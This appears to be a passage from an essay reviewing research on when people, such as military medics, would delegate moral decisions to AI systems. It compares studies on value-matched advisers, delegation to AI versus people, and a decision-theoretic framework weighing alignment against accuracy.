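In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of agreement. They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their basic values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, a friend's birthday party clashes with preparing for a presentation at work. The table shows the replies for someone who ranks caring for people close to her above achievement. It also shows how often participants said they would ask each kind of adviser, across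 all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shares with her | Advice and reason | Would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

People most often wanted to ask the adviser that appealed to their values but argued for the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people who seek advice may want to hear an alternative, provided it is based on something they care about.

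A simpler explanation may be that the researchers sometimes misjudged which decision a participant preferred, because they inferred it from the questionnaire instead of asking her. A woman who puts her friends first may still think that she should skip this particular party. The adviser labelled "reasons only" would then be the one that agreed with her completely. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not match what people would decide. Delegation surveys carry the same risk, since a program can fit a medic's profile and still differ from her on a particular case.

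Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or apologising. They could consult an adviser, have it draft a message for them to check, or let it act for them. Across these tasks, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that also shared their decisions. A medic might likewise want her adviser, but not her stand-in, to challenge her.

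The shift is hard to interpret, though, because participants could read the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks. When people let an adviser act for them, they chose the three kinds about equally often, so agreement of either sort seemed to make little difference to that choice.

### When the "medic" is a machine

Both SoarTech and the British researchers hid from participants whether a decision-maker was a person or a machine. They had good reason to, because a participant who dislikes machines might give every program the lowest rating, even one that decides as she does, leaving the researchers with nothing to compare. And if some of the decision-makers were human, as Turek originally planned, a general preference for people could look like a preference for those people's priorities.

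But researchers who hide whether a decision came from a person or a program can't tell how much medics would trust a program if they knew what it was. Suppose a close match adds one point to a medic's trust, and knowing that the decision-maker is a machine subtracts two. A blind survey would measure the first effect correctly but miss the second, so it wouldn't show that the medic would trust a closely matched program less than a badly matched colleague.

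Knowing the source of a decision could also change how much the match matters to a medic. She may forgive a colleague for favouring his friends but be disturbed if software favoured the same people, since friendship couldn't explain it. Researchers could test this by showing every medic the same decisions and telling half of them, chosen at random, that a machine made them. The result matters because an army that fields such a program will have to tell its medics what it is.

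Earlier research gives conflicting predictions about whom people would choose. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported that people preferred that humans make life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Hüholt and Szech explain in *Trusting machines with morality* (2026) that this aversion persisted even when the machine's decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray traced it to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

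Smith and colleagues report that Candrian and Scherer (2022) found the opposite preference in *Rise of the machines*, where participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. This was partly because the AI seemed to have no feelings or motives of its own, and an agent without motives is less likely to betray the person who relies on it. Bigman and Gray's participants held much the same belief about machines, but took it as a reason to keep them away from moral decisions.

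Hüholt and Szech tested the question with real money. Participants chose which of two charities would receive a donation. One would provide a mosquito net for one child and the other vitamin A supplements for seven children, both of which reduce the risk of death. Instead of choosing themselves, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI and the others could delegate it to another participant. The donation was hypothetical for about half of them, and for the rest the researchers paid out one donation in ten. The table shows how many people delegated in the larger of two studies, which included about 4,800 adults in Germany and the United States.

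| Donation | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to another person |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

People were more willing to delegate to the AI than to another person, and the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 14 when the donation was real. A purely hypothetical survey would have understated this difference.

The result doesn't refute Bigman and Gray, because the human alternative was another participant with no special expertise, whereas a medic might be choosing between a program and a trained colleague. Hüholt and Szech also cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about fictional layoffs, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to an AI than people deciding for others. People affected by the layoffs preferred a human. If triage is similar, medics may accept a program that their patients would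 refuse.

People also don't always delegate because they trust the decision-maker. In the smaller study, 44 per cent of those who delegated to an AI said that it would make a better decision, and 19 per cent said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent said that the person would decide better, and 44 per cent wanted to hand over responsibility. Taken at face value, these answers mean that people who chose the AI were more likely to trust its judgement, while those who chose a person were more likely to want someone else to take the blame.

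The larger study gives a reason to doubt this. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and at 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated AI the same in both cases. The researchers assigned everyone at random, and the AI was no more capable when the money was real. Hüholt and Szech infer that some people persuade themselves to trust a machine's judgement when it could relieve them of a real burden.

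The difference is small, but it is awkward for a programme that defines trust as willingness to delegate, because it suggests that people may sometimes be willing to delegate before they trust the decision-maker. The temptation to do so could be greatest when the decision is hardest. In the same study, 41 per cent of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy.

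### When people can keep the decision

Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants didn't delegate, and 70 per cent made the choice themselves even when the donation was real and an AI was available. A survey that forces people to choose between two programs can't identify those who would rather decide for themselves.

Park and colleagues let participants answer "None of them" when choosing advisers for the new tasks. Participants did so for 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult, 27 per cent about whom to let draft a message and 38 per cent about whom to let act. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the rise from 12 to 38 per cent reflects the adviser's role rather than the task. Participants knew that the advisers were AI systems and had already compared them on eight dilemmas.

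When forced to choose, 85 per cent of the programme's medics picked the aligned program. Suppose, as an illustration, that 38 per cent of medics would refuse to let any program act for them, and that refusal is unrelated to which program they prefer. Then only about 53 per cent would hand their patients to the aligned program if they could also refuse.

The people who refuse to delegate may also be the easiest to profile. Park and colleagues measured how strongly each participant preferred one of the competing values in the dilemmas to the other. The third of participants with the weakest preferences declined to let any adviser draft a message 16 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the third with the strongest. The pattern was weaker for consulting an adviser and not significant for letting one act. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is plausible,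 because a medic who cares a great deal about how her patients are treated has both a clear profile for an adviser to match and a strong reason to keep the decision herself.

When surveys offer degrees of automation, people often choose something between doing a task without AI and handing it over completely. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, including medical diagnosis. Respondents chose between no AI, a human leading with AI help, an AI leading with human help, and full automation. They most often wanted the human to lead with AI help, and full automation was not the closest option to the average answer for any task. Only about ten people judged each task, half imagining they would do it themselves and half imagining they would ask someone else to do it, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the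 result for any one task.

AI systems have improved greatly since then, and people may have become more willing to use them. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0 per cent of answers and none of it in 16.0 per cent. For medicine and physical health, they wanted it to do the entire task in only 10.4 per cent of answers. All the participants had used AI before, so the general public may be more reluctant.

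Respondents' trust followed a similar pattern, averaging 3.02 on a five-point scale for an AI agent working alone, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human–AI team. Some described, in their own words, handing over most of a task but approving the important steps. A medic can't give that answer in a survey that offers only program A and program B, although it may be the arrangement she would like best.

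Survey questions that name no alternative can make people look more willing to delegate to machines. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2023 survey of nearly 31,000 internet users in 35 countries. On average, 45.3 per cent agreed that they would let an "AI generated doctor" diagnose them, with national figures ranging from 26 to 71 per cent. Someone could agree because they prefer an AI diagnosis to none, but still choose a human doctor if one were available.

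Forcing medics to choose between two programs makes sense in a survey about emergencies. A medic who has forty casualties, or is wounded too, may have no human doctor to call and no time to decide for herself. Someone still has to choose which program takes over, so the army needs to know which one she prefers. For ordinary use, researchers would also have to ask whether she wants a program to take over at all, as the British trial did by letting medics decline.

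### When the better match is the worse delegate

A medic may be willing to delegate a decision to a program even when doing so is a mistake. Agreeing with the program can make the mistake harder to notice. Park and colleagues cite research in which people examined an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) set out three things a person should weigh before delegating to an agent: how closely its values match hers (alignment), how good its beliefs about the world are (accuracy), and what actions are open to it (reach). People often accept some misalignment in return for accuracy and reach. For example, an investor who resents an adviser's fees may still hire him because he knows the market better than she does.

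The same trade-off could arise in triage. Suppose a medic faces 100 decisions about whether to treat a comrade or a stranger first. In 80 of them, one man's need is clearly more urgent, and she wants him treated first, whoever he is. In the other 20, their needs are about equal, and she wants the comrade treated first. By her own values, treating the wrong man first loses 10 points when one need is clearly more urgent and 1 point when they are about equal.

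Program A applies her exact priorities but often misjudges injuries. Program B judges injuries better but ignores which unit a patient belongs to, so in the 20 near-ties it picks the stranger half the time.

| Who decides | Urgent cases misjudged | Cost of misjudging | Cost in near-ties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medic | 10% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Program A | 15% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Program B | 5% | 40 | 10 | 50 |

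Program A is the better match for the medic, but she would do better to decide for herself than to use it. She would do better still to use program B, even though B sometimes makes her comrades wait when she wouldn't. A would be the better of the two programs only if she deducted more than 8 points for each wrong choice in a near-tie.

A delegation survey could easily lead her to choose the wrong program. If the scenarios state how badly each patient is hurt, neither program can misjudge the injuries. She then loses nothing with program A and 10 points with program B, so she sensibly picks A. Injury scores like SoarTech's therefore hide differences in accuracy, which could matter more to her patients than the match does.

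Who should decide can also depend on what each candidate has access to. In an example by Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, and each can open a box or leave it shut. An opened box pays a random amount, which may be negative. Alice has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to the same three and two more, which average 2.5 and 5. Both leave the third box shut. If each is equally likely to face any of the boxes they have access to, the average payoff is 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob. Alice should therefore let Bob play for her, even though he is no wiser than she is. Similarly, a triage program with authority over evacuation helicopters might save patients whom the medic couldn't, but it could also do far more damage by sending a helicopter to the wrong place.

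Herrmann and colleagues also distinguish between delegating one kind of decision and delegating every decision. If the person and the agent share values and have the same options, she should hand over everything only if she totally trusts its beliefs:

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity that matters to her, such as the number of survivors, and t is any threshold. If she learns that the agent expects at least t survivors, she must also expect at least t. If their values may differ, she must meet a stricter condition and agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she knows what it believes and wants. Few people could say that of a colleague, let alone a program. A medic's choice on a dozen triage probes is therefore very weak support for letting a program take over her other decisions.

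The framework assumes that both parties are ideally rational, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true of people or AI systems. Their method of scoring a delegate can also mislead because it counts a missed gain twice, first by leaving it out of the winnings and then as a loss. In one example, Alice would receive nothing if she kept every box shut. By their score, she should pay Bob $50 to decide for her, although she would then lose money on average. Comparing expected results directly, as in the triage example, avoids this problem.

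The medic also needs to know how accurate each program is, which she can't judge from her opinion of its choices. An army can use ordinary testing to count how often a program is wrong about whether a comrade is bleeding internally, even though there may be no right answer about whether he should be treated first. Researchers could show medics these error rates before asking whom they would let decide, and include the medic herself among the options.
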